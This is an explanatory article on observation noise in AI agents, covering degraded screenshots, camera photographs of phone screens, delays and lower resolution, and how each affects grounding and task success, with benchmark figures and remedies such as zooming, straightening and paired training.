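# Observation noise in AI agents: degraded screenshots, shortened text and faulty sensor readings

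## What an agent observes and how observations go wrong

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on an environment, such as a web browser, a desktop computer, a command line, a simulated house or a robot arm. In most current agents, a large language model makes the decisions. The model has no direct contact with the environment, so at each step the surrounding software gives it an observation, such as a screenshot or the text that a command printed. The model chooses an action, such as a click, and the software carries it out and returns a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit.

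An agent can fail a task well within its abilities because it received a faulty observation. Compression may make the small labels in a screenshot illegible, or the page may change between the screenshot and the click. Such faults are called observation noise, and they affect only the agent's information. If the "Submit" button on a form is blurred in a screenshot, the button still works and the user still wants the form sent.

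### One button, six channels

An observation channel is one source of observations. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of self-hosted shops, forums and other websites for testing agents, offers the same page through three channels. The first is a screenshot, which is a grid of pixels. The second is the HTML, the page's source text, from which the browser builds a tree of elements called the DOM (document object model). The third is the accessibility tree, a compact extract of the DOM that lists the role, text and properties of each relevant element. Browsers produce it for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users.

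A developer can also run optical character recognition (OCR) on the screenshot to convert the text in it into characters. Agents that work on a command line receive the terminal output of their commands. Agents in robots and simulated worlds receive sensor readings, such as a distance or a list of objects that a detector found in a camera image.

Here is how a blue button labelled "Log in" might reach an agent through each channel.

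| Channel | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | A blue patch of 96 × 32 pixels, somewhere in a picture of the whole page |
| HTML and DOM | `<button id="login-btn" class="btn btn-primary" type="submit">Log in</button>`, nested among hundreds of other elements |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Log in", focusable` |
| OCR | `Log in`, with the coordinates of a box around the words |
| Terminal output | Nothing, unless a command searches the page source and prints the matching line: `212: <button id="login-btn"` and so on |
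| Sensor reading | From a camera and object detector aimed at the screen: `button, confidence 0.91, x 640, y 410` |

The channel also determines how the agent can act. With a screenshot alone, the agent has to work out where on the screen to click, a skill known as grounding, and it can miss by a few pixels. With an accessibility tree, it picks an element from a list. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an "Add to Cart" button is numbered 1582, and the agent clicks it by giving that number. This prevents near misses, but the agent can't select the button if it is missing from the list.

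No observation channel is best everywhere. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software, finds that page structure is the most precise source when a program exposes it, but a poor one when the program draws its own graphics or arrives as a video stream. Screenshots work almost anywhere, but small targets remain hard. OCR and similar parsers recover some structure from the screenshot, but the agent may then reason confidently from a faulty transcript. Some systems also leave out information deliberately. WebArena has an option to restrict every channel to the part of the page in view, because a whole page may not fit into the model's input.

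### The formal picture

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework from control theory that goes back to 1965. It has four parts that matter here:

- The state *s* is how the environment actually is. For the login page it includes the layout, the contents of the form and the server's record of who has logged in.
- The action *a* is what the agent does, such as clicking at a given point.
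- The transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state *s′*, given the current state and the action.
- The observation function *Z*(*o* | *s*) gives the probability of each observation *o*, given the true state.

The agent never receives the state *s* itself. It forms a belief about the state from its past observations and actions, and chooses its next action from that same history. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) adds the user's goal and a reward to these parts, and treats the belief as the basis of everything the agent does. Observations can leave out most of the state even when nothing is broken. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the true state may include millions of files, service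 settings and system logs, far more than a language model could read.

Observation noise, then, changes only *Z*. States, actions, transitions and the test of success stay the same. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) expresses the same idea as *o* = *F*(*s*, *e*), where the observation depends on the true state and an error term. Noise can still completely change the course of a run, but only by affecting which actions the agent chooses.

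Observation noise affects an agent differently from action noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, consider a controller that receives the full state. Slight errors in its actions become part of the transition function's randomness, so the world is less predictable but the controller still observes it completely. When the observations are slightly wrong, the controller has to infer which state it is in.

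Published tests of "noise" often include changes to the true state as well as to the agent's observation of it. A pop-up over the login button, for example, changes the true state because the agent may have to close it before logging in. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any outside disturbance of an agent's perception, understanding or execution as noise. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines robustness over disturbed states, observations and transitions. Their totals therefore mix the effects of damaged information with those of longer or harder tasks.

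### Loss, falsification and delay

Loss means the observation contains less information than it should. Halving the screenshot's width and height shrinks the login button from 3,072 pixels to 768. Truncation, which cuts an observation off at a length limit, may remove the button altogether. Formally, states that used to produce different observations now produce the same one. An agent can sometimes detect the loss, because blur is visible and truncated text may end with a notice that more follows. It can then zoom in or scroll.

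A falsified observation indicates the wrong state. For example, an OCR program reads an invoice total of 1,500 as 7,500, or a detector reports a cup on an empty table. Nothing in the observation marks the error. A missed object can count as either lost information or falsification. A detector that leaves a cup off its list has lost information, but an agent that assumes the list is complete will wrongly believe there is no cup.

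A delayed observation was accurate when it was captured but may be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem in browsers to the time the model takes to decide, during which scripts, timers and network responses keep changing the page. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a mean delay of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The sample is small and the study was designed to examine deliberate attacks, but the delay exists even without an attacker.

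Slowness alone does not show that a stale observation caused a failure. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) separates four moments: the environment changes, the observation becomes available, the agent commits to a decision, and the application receives the action. The relevant evidence may disappear before the agent observes it, the agent may keep using an old observation when a newer one is available, or the decision may be right when the agent makes it but wrong by the time the application receives the click. The total delay can be the same in all three cases.

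The formal model needs a small change to handle delay. A late observation depends on an earlier state, but *Z*(*o* | *s*) depends only on the current one, so the state has to be enlarged. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) notes that a partially observable process with delays is still a partially observable process, with a particular structure. For random delays, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) adds to the state a buffer of all observations that have not yet arrived, which makes the state and observation spaces exponentially larger. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) treats delayed and missing observations as separate settings, which makes sense because only delayed observations can still correct a belief.

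### How small errors compound

If a task takes 20 steps and every one has to be right, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes with probability 0.99²⁰, about 82%. If noise lowers its accuracy to 97% of steps, success falls to 0.97²⁰, about 54%. If the agent notices and repairs half of these errors, only 1.5% of steps go wrong for good, and success rises to 0.985²⁰, about 74%.

The same arithmetic gives the length of task that an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives that an agent with step accuracy *p* reaches a success rate *s* on tasks of about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. An agent therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at 99% step accuracy, or 23 steps at 97%. The paper explicitly assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, that the probability of success stays the same throughout, and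 that the agent never corrects itself. The repair example relaxes only the last assumption.

Errors in real agents are not independent, and this mostly works against the agents. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values, asked them to keep a running sum, and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. Later answers got worse as the number of planted errors rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. The planted errors were bookkeeping mistakes, but a misread screen also enters the record the agent uses to choose its next step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

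*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares measured success rates with the formula's predictions, which assume a constant error rate. The model Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on tasks about four times as long, but the model solved 22.2%. The average over all ten models tested rose slightly between long and very long tasks, from 50.5% to 52.1%, which no constant error rate can produce.

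Agents repair errors less often than the example with half the errors suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Misread or dropped observations started 11% of the failures. A median of 8.5 steps passed between these errors and the visible failure, compared with 5 for facts that an agent had made up. The 8.5 figure comes from only ten runs, and a language model did the labelling, but its agreement with human readers was not checked.

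Wang and colleagues use a small model with invented parameters to show how much repair matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About one run in ten survives 100 steps without repair, compared with about six in ten when each step has a 25% chance of repairing an error.

Observation noise can also make errors at different steps dependent, because the same damage often recurs. If an OCR program misreads a certain typeface, it will probably repeat the mistake on a second reading, including when the agent uses it to check its work. Recurring damage can also raise the average success rate. Suppose the 3% of bad steps all fall in the same 3% of tasks, whose pages are illegible. Those tasks fail every time, but overall success is 97%, not the 54% expected if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap*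 (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model and not a confirmed law. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly proposes a constant failure rate as a baseline from which to measure deviations.

### How to measure sensitivity

The basic experiment runs the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with clean observations and once with noisy ones. The clean baseline is the success rate with clean observations. The absolute drop is the fall in success rate in percentage points, and the relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean baseline. The two measures can rank agents very differently. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, one agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and another from 31.3% to 17.9%. Their absolute drops are nearly equal, at 14.2 and 13.4 points, but their relative drops are 16.6% and 42.9%.

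The absolute drop is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the first agent, because it shows how many more tasks will fail. The relative drop is better for comparing agents of unequal skill, but it becomes erratic when the baseline is low. An agent that completes only six tasks without noise has a 50% drop if it loses three of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide success with noise by success without it and cap the result at 1. The cap keeps the score between 0 and 1 but hides any case in which noise helped.

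Testing an agent at one noise level gives a single point on its sensitivity curve, which plots success against the strength of the noise. An agent that declines steadily along this curve needs different treatment from one that holds up until the labels become illegible and then collapses. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained controllers for simulated walking bodies at several noise levels. On the two harder tasks, mild observation noise already did severe damage, while noise in the actions caused a noticeable drop only at higher settings. They warn that the two noise scales are not comparable. Blur in pixels and the percentage of misread characters are not comparable either. Because heavy noise pushes all methods towards the score of random behaviour, Bordne and Biedenkapp also rescale each result between that score and the best score reached at the same noise level.

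The measured effect of noise also depends on how many attempts an agent gets. Wu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task and noise cuts that chance from 80% to 50%, its best-of-three success rate falls from 99% to 88%, so a loss of 30 points per run looks like a loss of about 12. For a weak agent, best-of-three scoring makes the loss look larger, and a fall from 20% to 10% per run becomes a fall from 49% to 27%.

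Because tasks differ in difficulty, an agent's single-run success rate isn't enough to calculate how often it will solve a task at least once, or every time, over several runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally likely to be solved, the agent would have solved 88% at least once. The single-run rate is more relevant to a user who gets one attempt, and the all-five rate to a user who needs the same task done correctly every time.

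Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran identical evaluations ten times on 500 programming tasks, and single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the model to its least random mode did not remove this variation. Some tasks will therefore change from success to failure between a clean and a noisy run even if the noise has no effect. Running the clean condition twice shows how many tasks change by chance.

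With 300 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a single score is almost 6 points either way. Comparing two separate sets of 300 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Using the same tasks in both conditions helps, because task difficulty then affects both scores equally. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives 2.80 × *s*/√*n* as the smallest difference that such a paired test detects 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. If one task in five changes its outcome between the two conditions, 300 tasks are enough to detect a drop of about 7 points. A reported drop of 2 or 3 points from single runs on a few hundred tasks is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

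Running the same tasks more times reduces only part of the uncertainty. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a new version of a coding agent beat the old one by 4.10 points on 128 tasks, 2.9 standard deviations beyond the variation between runs. But the tasks came from only 19 software projects, and the gain no longer met the study's threshold for significance when the test allowed for the possibility of drawing different projects.

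## Finding a button in blurred, noisy and photographed screens

A grounding test checks only whether a model can find one element on one screen. The model receives an image and an instruction such as "click the Submit button", and answers with a point, which is correct if it lies inside the outline of the right element. Because the model doesn't have to plan or keep track of history, a miss means that it failed to find what the instruction described. In the middle of a long agent task, the same wrong click might also come from a misunderstood goal or a poor choice of action.

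### Blur and grain added by software

Ordinary image noise seems to make it only slightly harder for models to find targets in an otherwise clean screenshot. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, added random grain, blur, colour shifts and contrast changes to images from ScreenSpot-V2, a standard set of 1,272 grounding instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. Without these changes, OS-Atlas-Base-7B found 82.33% of the targets and UGround-V1-7B found 86.81%. The largest drop from noise was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas under blur. It's unclear whether that figure is in percentage points or relative to the clean score, but the model still found 77% or 78% of the targets. Shrinking the screenshots reduced both models' accuracy far more than noise did.

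The paper's main text doesn't give the strength of the noise, so these results can't be plotted as a sensitivity curve. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) provides a short curve, though for models exploring appliances rather than for pure grounding. It uses Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and σ, in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 55.04% of tasks with clean images, 51.85% at σ = 1, 40.92% at σ = 3 and 38.53% at σ = 5. Two thirds of the total loss came between σ = 1 and σ = 3. Heavy image compression lowered the model's success rate by only 3.9 points.

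*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) blurred screenshots much more heavily, at σ = 12, which makes ordinary interface text illegible. Its 994 instructions identify a target by its relation to another element, such as the icon to the right of "Save". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 22.0% right on the undamaged images, 16.7% on the blurred ones and 6.5% when a blank canvas replaced the screenshot. Jahin and Parvez conclude that models rely more on the overall layout than on reading labels, since blurring the labels lowered the score only modestly.

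The evidence for this is weak, and the best reason to doubt it comes from another of the paper's controls. When given a screenshot from a different question about the same kind of relation, the model scored 14.8%, though the only useful information in that screenshot was where such targets tend to be. The right screenshot raises accuracy by 15.5 points over a blank canvas, and blur removes about a third of that gain. Compared with the wrong screenshot, the right one raises accuracy by only 7.2 points, and blur removes 5.3 of them, or about three quarters. The wrong screenshot is the better baseline for judging how much the model learns from the screen in front of it. Accuracy with the blurred images was 1.9 points above that baseline, or about 19 questions out of 994.

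The low baseline causes a second problem. Only 290 of the questions use real desktop screenshots. A program drew the other 704 from a fixed template with a toolbar, a sidebar and a grid of tiles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30.0% on the drawn screens and 2.8% on the real ones, which is about eight correct answers. Blur could hardly lower the score on real screens any further, so the result mostly applies to drawn screens with large targets. More than half of the model's correct answers came from one kind of question, about the order of items in a list, where it scored 81%.

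Blur also smears icons and the edges of buttons, as Jahin and Parvez acknowledge, so it can't separate the effect of losing text from that of losing shapes. They propose three better experiments but did not run them: covering all text with grey blocks, replacing it with random strings of the same length, and swapping icons for similar-looking ones with other meanings. Until someone runs them, the result shows only that a badly blurred drawing of an interface still helps a weak model somewhat.

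Their work also describes how image resizing can distort grounding scores. Providers of commercial models often shrink large images before the model receives them, and the model then answers in the coordinates of the smaller image. Unless the test software converts the answer back, a correct click counts as a miss. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution professional software, 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed this correction. Without it, the model would have appeared very poor at locating targets because of a fault in the test.

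### The same page, drawn differently

A sharp screenshot can still differ from those a model was trained on. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) took 390 steps from archived websites and redrew each page in three ways: at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and with new styling and shuffled buttons. This tests whether grounding survives changes that shouldn't matter, though it isn't observation noise in the strict sense, because the screenshot accurately shows the changed page.

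The three models tested were all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and differ only in their later training. When the instruction named the target directly, the 70% zoom lowered their accuracy by 3.3 to 6.2 percentage points, from clean baselines between 87% and 93%. The drop was 4.9 to 7.9 points when the instruction located the target relative to a neighbour, as in "the button above Email". Smaller text and new styling had almost no net effect.

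The averages don't show how many individual predictions changed. Restyling changed the outcome of 698 out of 4,680 predictions, nearly as many as the 726 that zooming changed. Restyling made 378 right predictions wrong and 320 wrong ones right, so the changes almost cancelled out. Zooming made 485 right predictions wrong and 241 wrong ones right. An agent's user would notice both kinds of instability, because after a redesign the agent may fail to find a button it found yesterday, even if its average score hasn't changed.

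*GUI-Perturbed* attributes the zoom effect to memorised positions, and describes models clicking where the target was at the original scale. Smaller buttons are a simpler explanation, and probably account for part of the drop. At 70% zoom, a button covers 49% of its former area, so the same small error in aim is more likely to miss. The text-shrinking test can't rule this out, because it shrank only the lettering, by at most a fifth, and left the buttons roughly where they were.

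Fine-tuning one of the models on 6,500 examples from redrawn pages made it slightly worse on average, and 25,000 examples made it worse still. With the larger set, its score on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Training on a mixture of ordinary screenshots also made it worse, so the problem may be the training method, which adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters.

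### One phone screen, seventeen images

Zhao and colleagues left out changes of lighting and perspective because they reasoned that sensors don't affect interfaces. That is true for an agent that copies the screen directly from the operating system, but an assistant in a pair of smart glasses may see its user's phone only through a camera. *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy drops when the screen is seen through a camera. It is the most informative of the single-image tests because it keeps everything else fixed.

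They collected 536 screenshots from 102 iPhone and Android apps and displayed each one, full screen, on the phone it came from. People wearing a camera device then held the phone naturally in one hand and photographed the screen. The devices were two generations of Meta's Aria research glasses and two headsets, the Meta Quest 3 and the Samsung Galaxy XR. Each screen was photographed with every device in a dark room, a lit room, outdoor shade and direct sun, which produced 16 photographs to go with the native screenshot.

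The 3,250 instructions are the same for all 17 images. The researchers wrote them using only the native screenshots, because choosing targets from the photographs would have favoured elements that photograph well. They marked the right answer in each photograph by locating the four corners of the phone's screen and calculating where each button would appear in perspective. People checked every image, and their corrections changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.16 points.

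The photographs are probably easier to interpret than those taken in everyday use. Annotators chose frames with clear screen content from the Aria glasses' video. They also discarded any image that cut off a target. Outdoors, the phones ran at full brightness.

A photograph differs from a screenshot in several ways at once, so the researchers built two intermediate images:

- The resized image is the native screenshot, scaled down until the target is as large as in the photograph, on a plain grey background.
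- The warped image is the native screenshot again, this time projected at the right angle onto the phone in the actual photograph, with the real hand and room around it.

The warped image has the same size, tilt and surroundings as the photograph, but its screen content was not photographed. The remaining differences come from the camera and the lighting: blur, reflections, poor exposure, lost contrast, and dark bands that probably appear when the screen's refresh and the camera's exposure are out of sync.

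### Where the accuracy goes

Ten open models averaged 94.8% accuracy on native screenshots, 85.4% on resized images, 77.7% on warped ones and 48.5% on photographs. Of the 46.3-point drop from native screenshots to photographs, shrinking the target accounts for 9.4 points (20%), tilt and background for 7.7 (17%), and the camera's effect on the screen content for 29.2 (63%). The 95% confidence interval for the camera's effect is 28.7 to 29.8 points, so random variation in which screens were chosen can't explain why it is the largest.

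A breakdown of this kind can depend on the order of the steps. *GlassGround* makes it possible to check this because it also includes photographs that software has straightened to fill the frame. These show the screen content as the camera captured it, but without the tilt, small size or background. The ten models averaged 63.1% on them. The average therefore falls 31.7 points from native screenshots to straightened photographs, and another 14.7 points with the original framing. The camera accounts for 68% of the drop in this order and 63% in the other, so it is the larger factor either way.

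The camera's share of the drop was also similar across models, with all ten losing between 27.5 and 31.4 points from warped image to photograph. The effect of tilt and background varied more, lowering UI-Venus-2-9B's score by 3.5 points and Muse Glimmer-30B's by 17.9. Muse Glimmer came second of the ten on native screenshots and last on photographs, while Qwen3.8-27B went from last to first. A developer who picks a model for smart glasses by its screenshot score could easily pick the wrong one.

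The 48.5% average depends heavily on the equipment. The table gives the ten-model average for each device and lighting condition, in per cent.

| Device and image size in pixels | Lit room | Dark room | Outdoor shade | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest 3, 3840 × 2160 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 47.0 |
| Galaxy XR, 2560 × 2560 | 79.4 | 64.0 | 74.9 | 38.4 |
| Aria Gen 2, 2560 × 1920 | 65.9 | 54.9 | 39.4 | 17.7 |
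| Aria Gen 1, 1408 × 1408 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 9.0 | 5.6 |

Without the oldest glasses, the average would be 60%. The overall figure depends partly on which four devices the researchers owned, so it is not a good measure of the effect of using a camera in general. The pattern within each row is more dependable. Direct sun was the worst condition on every device and for every open model.

To save money, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on only 500 of the tasks. The ten open models average 48.5% on the photographs in this subset, the same as on the full set, so the subset is a fair sample. The researchers chose the two commercial models for speed and ran them with little reasoning, so the results don't show the best that either company can do. The next table compares all the models on the same 500 tasks, in per cent.

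| Image | Ten open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native screenshot | 95.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Resized | 85.5 | 90.1 | 86.6 |
| Warped | 77.8 | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Photograph | 48.5 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| Photograph, with a second look at a crop | 59.6 | 76.8 | 61.3 |
| Photograph, straightened automatically | 63.2 | 70.0 | 46.7 |

Sonnet lost 26.9 points between the native screenshot and the photograph, and Luna lost 37.5. Tilt and background hurt neither model. Both did better on the warped image than on the resized one, perhaps because a phone in a hand is more familiar than a small screenshot on a grey field. The camera therefore accounts for an even larger share of the total loss than it does for the open models, at about 92% for Sonnet and 82% for Luna. Better models seem to have largely solved the geometry, leaving picture quality as the remaining problem.

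Claude Fable 5.1, which comes from the same company as Sonnet, drafted most of the instructions, and people then reviewed them. Its phrasing might suit Sonnet, but there is little sign of this on native screenshots, where Sonnet leads Luna by only 1.4 points.

Sonnet's results also help to separate missing information from information that a model fails to use. On indoor images from the oldest glasses, the open models found about 20% of the targets, while Sonnet found 59% in the dark room and 66% in the lit one, so the images evidently contained information that the open models failed to use. Outdoors, with the same glasses, Sonnet found 27% in shade and 14% in sun. It is not yet known whether those photographs still contain enough information to find the targets, because *GlassGround* has no human score for them.

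### Zooming, straightening and retraining

The remedy that takes the least extra work is to have the model locate the button twice. In the version that *GlassGround* calls ReGround, the model makes a first guess, software cuts out a region around it with half the width and height of the image, and the model tries again on the enlarged crop. This raised the ten-model average on photographs from 48.5% to 59.4%.

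Zooming works because it spreads a small target over more tokens, the units in which these models process an image. The models divide an image into patches, and in Qwen3-VL each resulting token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 20-pixel icon doesn't fill one. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy climbs steeply until a target spans about three tokens on its shorter side, and much more slowly after that.

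Zooming in can make a model much more accurate on native screenshots. In *Zoom in, Click out*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly narrow its view around its own guesses, which raised UI-Venus-72B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.9% to 73.1%. But they also collected cases in which the model was right at first and wrong after zooming, because the crop had removed the surroundings that distinguished the target from a lookalike. For example, a close-up of a "Delete" button doesn't show which table row it belongs to.

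The right amount of zoom depends on the target. On the same benchmark, *AdaGround* reports 63.5% accuracy for a fixed crop and 59.6% for a crop fitted to the target's estimated size, but at least one of the two was right 68.9% of the time. To choose between them, it draws a red circle at each proposed click, asks the model whether the circle is on the right element, and uses the click the model rates higher.

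In the *GlassGround* experiment, zooming cut the combined loss from shrinking, tilt and background from 17.1 points to 5.0, but the loss from the camera rose from 29.2 to 30.5. A native screenshot contains fine detail that the model misses at normal size but can use after zooming. If glare or blur destroyed the detail in a photograph before the camera saved it, enlarging the image can't recover it. Zooming also depends on the model's first guess, because except near the edges of the image, the crop contains the target only if that guess was off by no more than a quarter of the image's width horizontally and a quarter of its height vertically.

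Straightening the photograph works better than zooming for most models. A small detector finds the corners of the phone, and software stretches the screen into a front-facing rectangle. The ten open models averaged 63.0% with straightening and one attempt per task, compared with 59.4% with zooming and two attempts. Using corners checked by people gave 63.1%, so better corner detection would add almost nothing.

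The average hides large differences between models. Straightening raised Muse Glimmer, the model that coped worst with tilt, from 39.8% to 69.2%, but left Sonnet where it was. GPT-6 Luna fell from 58.4% to 46.7%, and still fell to 47.5% when people supplied the corners, which rules out bad corner detection as the cause. Tilt hadn't hurt Luna, which explains why straightening didn't help it, but not why it lost 11 points. Perhaps the stretching produces textures that Luna handles badly. Anyone who adds this step to an agent should test it with the particular model, because preprocessing that helps many models can seriously harm another.

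The third approach changes the model itself. *GlassGround* introduces a training method called PairDistill, which uses pairs of images of the same screen, one native and one photographed. It works with two copies of a model:

1. The first copy, the teacher, stays fixed and processes the native screenshot.
2. The second copy, the student, processes the photograph and learns to give the target's coordinates in it.
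3. Software extracts each copy's internal representation of the target area, a list of numbers, and subtracts the average for the whole image.
4. A penalty of 1 − cos(*z*ₚ, *z*ₙ) pushes the student's representation *z*ₚ towards the teacher's representation *z*ₙ. The penalty is zero when the two point in the same direction.

After training, the student works from the photograph alone. The training set had 4,636 pairs, made from separate Android screenshots with the phone and camera on fixed stands. On the benchmark's photographs, accuracy rose 9.4 points to 64.5% for UI-Venus-2-9B and 12.2 points to 58.0% for MAI-UI-8B. Accuracy on native screenshots changed by at most 0.8 points. The models also improved on iPhone screens and on the two devices not included in training, so they did not simply learn the quirks of one camera.

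Most of the benefit came from training on photographs rather than from the pairing. Training on coordinates alone, with the same images and random rescaling, brought UI-Venus to 61.8% and MAI-UI to 54.3%, about 70% of the full gain. Matching the representations added another 2.7 and 3.7 points, respectively.

Unlike zooming, this training reduced the loss from the camera, by 6.0 points for UI-Venus and 5.3 for MAI-UI. The two methods complement each other, and together they brought UI-Venus to 69.6% and MAI-UI to 64.4%. UI-Venus still finds about 96% of the targets in native screenshots, so more than half of its original loss remains. On the 500 shared tasks, it comes close to Sonnet's unaided accuracy only when it uses both methods.

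PairDistill succeeded where the fine-tuning in *GUI-Perturbed* failed. PairDistill adjusts more than ten times as large a share of the model's parameters, including parts of the vision system, and it had much more lost accuracy to recover. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

### From one click to a whole task

Suppose a phone task takes six taps. If each tap succeeded independently at the ten-model average, the whole task would succeed 73% of the time with native screenshots and about 1% of the time with photographs. The 1% figure is too low because conditions don't change at random between taps. Someone who starts a task in a lit room with a good headset will probably finish it there. If each user stays in one of the 16 combinations of device and lighting for all six taps, the same accuracies give an average success rate of about 9%, with nearly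 all successes coming from the two headsets. This estimate still assumes that taps are independent within each combination and that failed taps can't be retried.

A grounding test gives an agent one image and one attempt, but in practice an agent can notice that a click did nothing, take a new picture, or ask the user to tilt the phone out of the sun. *GlassGround* comes with a video of a working prototype, in which a Galaxy XR headset highlights the next button while a user completes three tasks in the iPhone's settings, six steps in all. After each step, another model checks whether the screen has changed as expected. The video is a demonstration rather than an evaluation, and the user could ignore a highlight that was obviously in the wrong place.

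Grounding tests also leave out part of the task, because the instruction already says what to click. An agent booking a flight has to read the times and prices to decide that it should choose the 9:40 departure. Blur might make the fares unreadable but leave the "Select" buttons easy to find. The agent could then book the wrong flight, even though its grounding score would barely drop.

Published scores show that the ability to find buttons can be only loosely connected to the ability to complete tasks. *GUI-Perturbed* lists UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 89.7% on ScreenSpot-V2 and GTA1-7B at 92.4%. On OSWorld, a set of complete desktop tasks, they scored 27.4% and 45.2%. However, OpenAI's o3 did the planning for GTA1 on OSWorld, so most of the gap there may have nothing to do with finding buttons.

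Finally, a grounding test counts every miss the same, even though a tap on an empty part of the screen may only waste a step while a tap on a neighbouring "Delete" button may delete a user's file. Jahin and Parvez partly separated such cases by sorting 18,886 answers from 19 models by where they landed. Depending on the type of question, 60% to 92% landed on neither the target nor its designated lookalike. The classification doesn't separate the clicks in this group that would have done nothing from those that would have pressed a different button.

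## Desktop tasks at lower screen resolution

AgentHijack, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how smaller screenshots affect agents' performance on whole desktop tasks rather than single clicks.

AgentHijack uses the 369 tasks of OSWorld, in which an agent operates an Ubuntu computer with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. One task is to make Bing the browser's main search engine. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the computer. Sun and colleagues combined every task with each of nine disturbances, giving 3,321 tests. Some disturbances, such as a lost network connection, change the computer itself, while others, including lower resolution, change only the screenshot.

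### A smaller picture of the same desktop

Sun and colleagues describe the resolution condition as a simulation of changed hardware or display settings, but their algorithm only shrinks each screenshot before passing it to the agent. The desktop itself stays at 1920 × 1080 pixels, and every button keeps its place and function, so this is observation noise in the strict sense.

In AgentHijack the whole interface stays in view, and a button of 96 × 32 pixels shrinks to 48 × 16 pixels in the image. Changing the display setting to 960 × 540 would usually leave the button at its original size, but only a quarter as much of the interface would fit on the screen. Some toolbars would fold into menus, and the agent would have to scroll more.

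The default scale is 0.5, so the main results are for 960 × 540 images, which have a quarter of the original pixels. Sun and colleagues also tested one model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and their improved version of it at 1440 × 810 and 480 × 270, which keep 56% and 6% of the pixels. They report that performance declines gradually as the image shrinks.

Two other conditions are useful comparisons because they also alter only the screenshot. One scatters 50 red stars over the image, sometimes on top of buttons. The other adds a large subtitle, "Choose a Song to Play", near the bottom.

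### How far success falls

The table gives the success rates in per cent. The UI-TARS models are open models trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces, and the others are general-purpose.

| Model | Clean baseline | Half-size screenshots | Stars | Subtitle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21 | 11.69 | 23.31 | 22.75 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 22.38 | 14.32 | 20.36 | 19.32 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 16.20 | 10.03 | 13.41 | 15.59 |
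| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99 | 6.38 | 9.45 | 10.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 6.98 | 6.64 | 6.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.82 | 2.56 | 3.66 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24 | 3.68 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23 | 2.54 | 2.82 | 2.54 |
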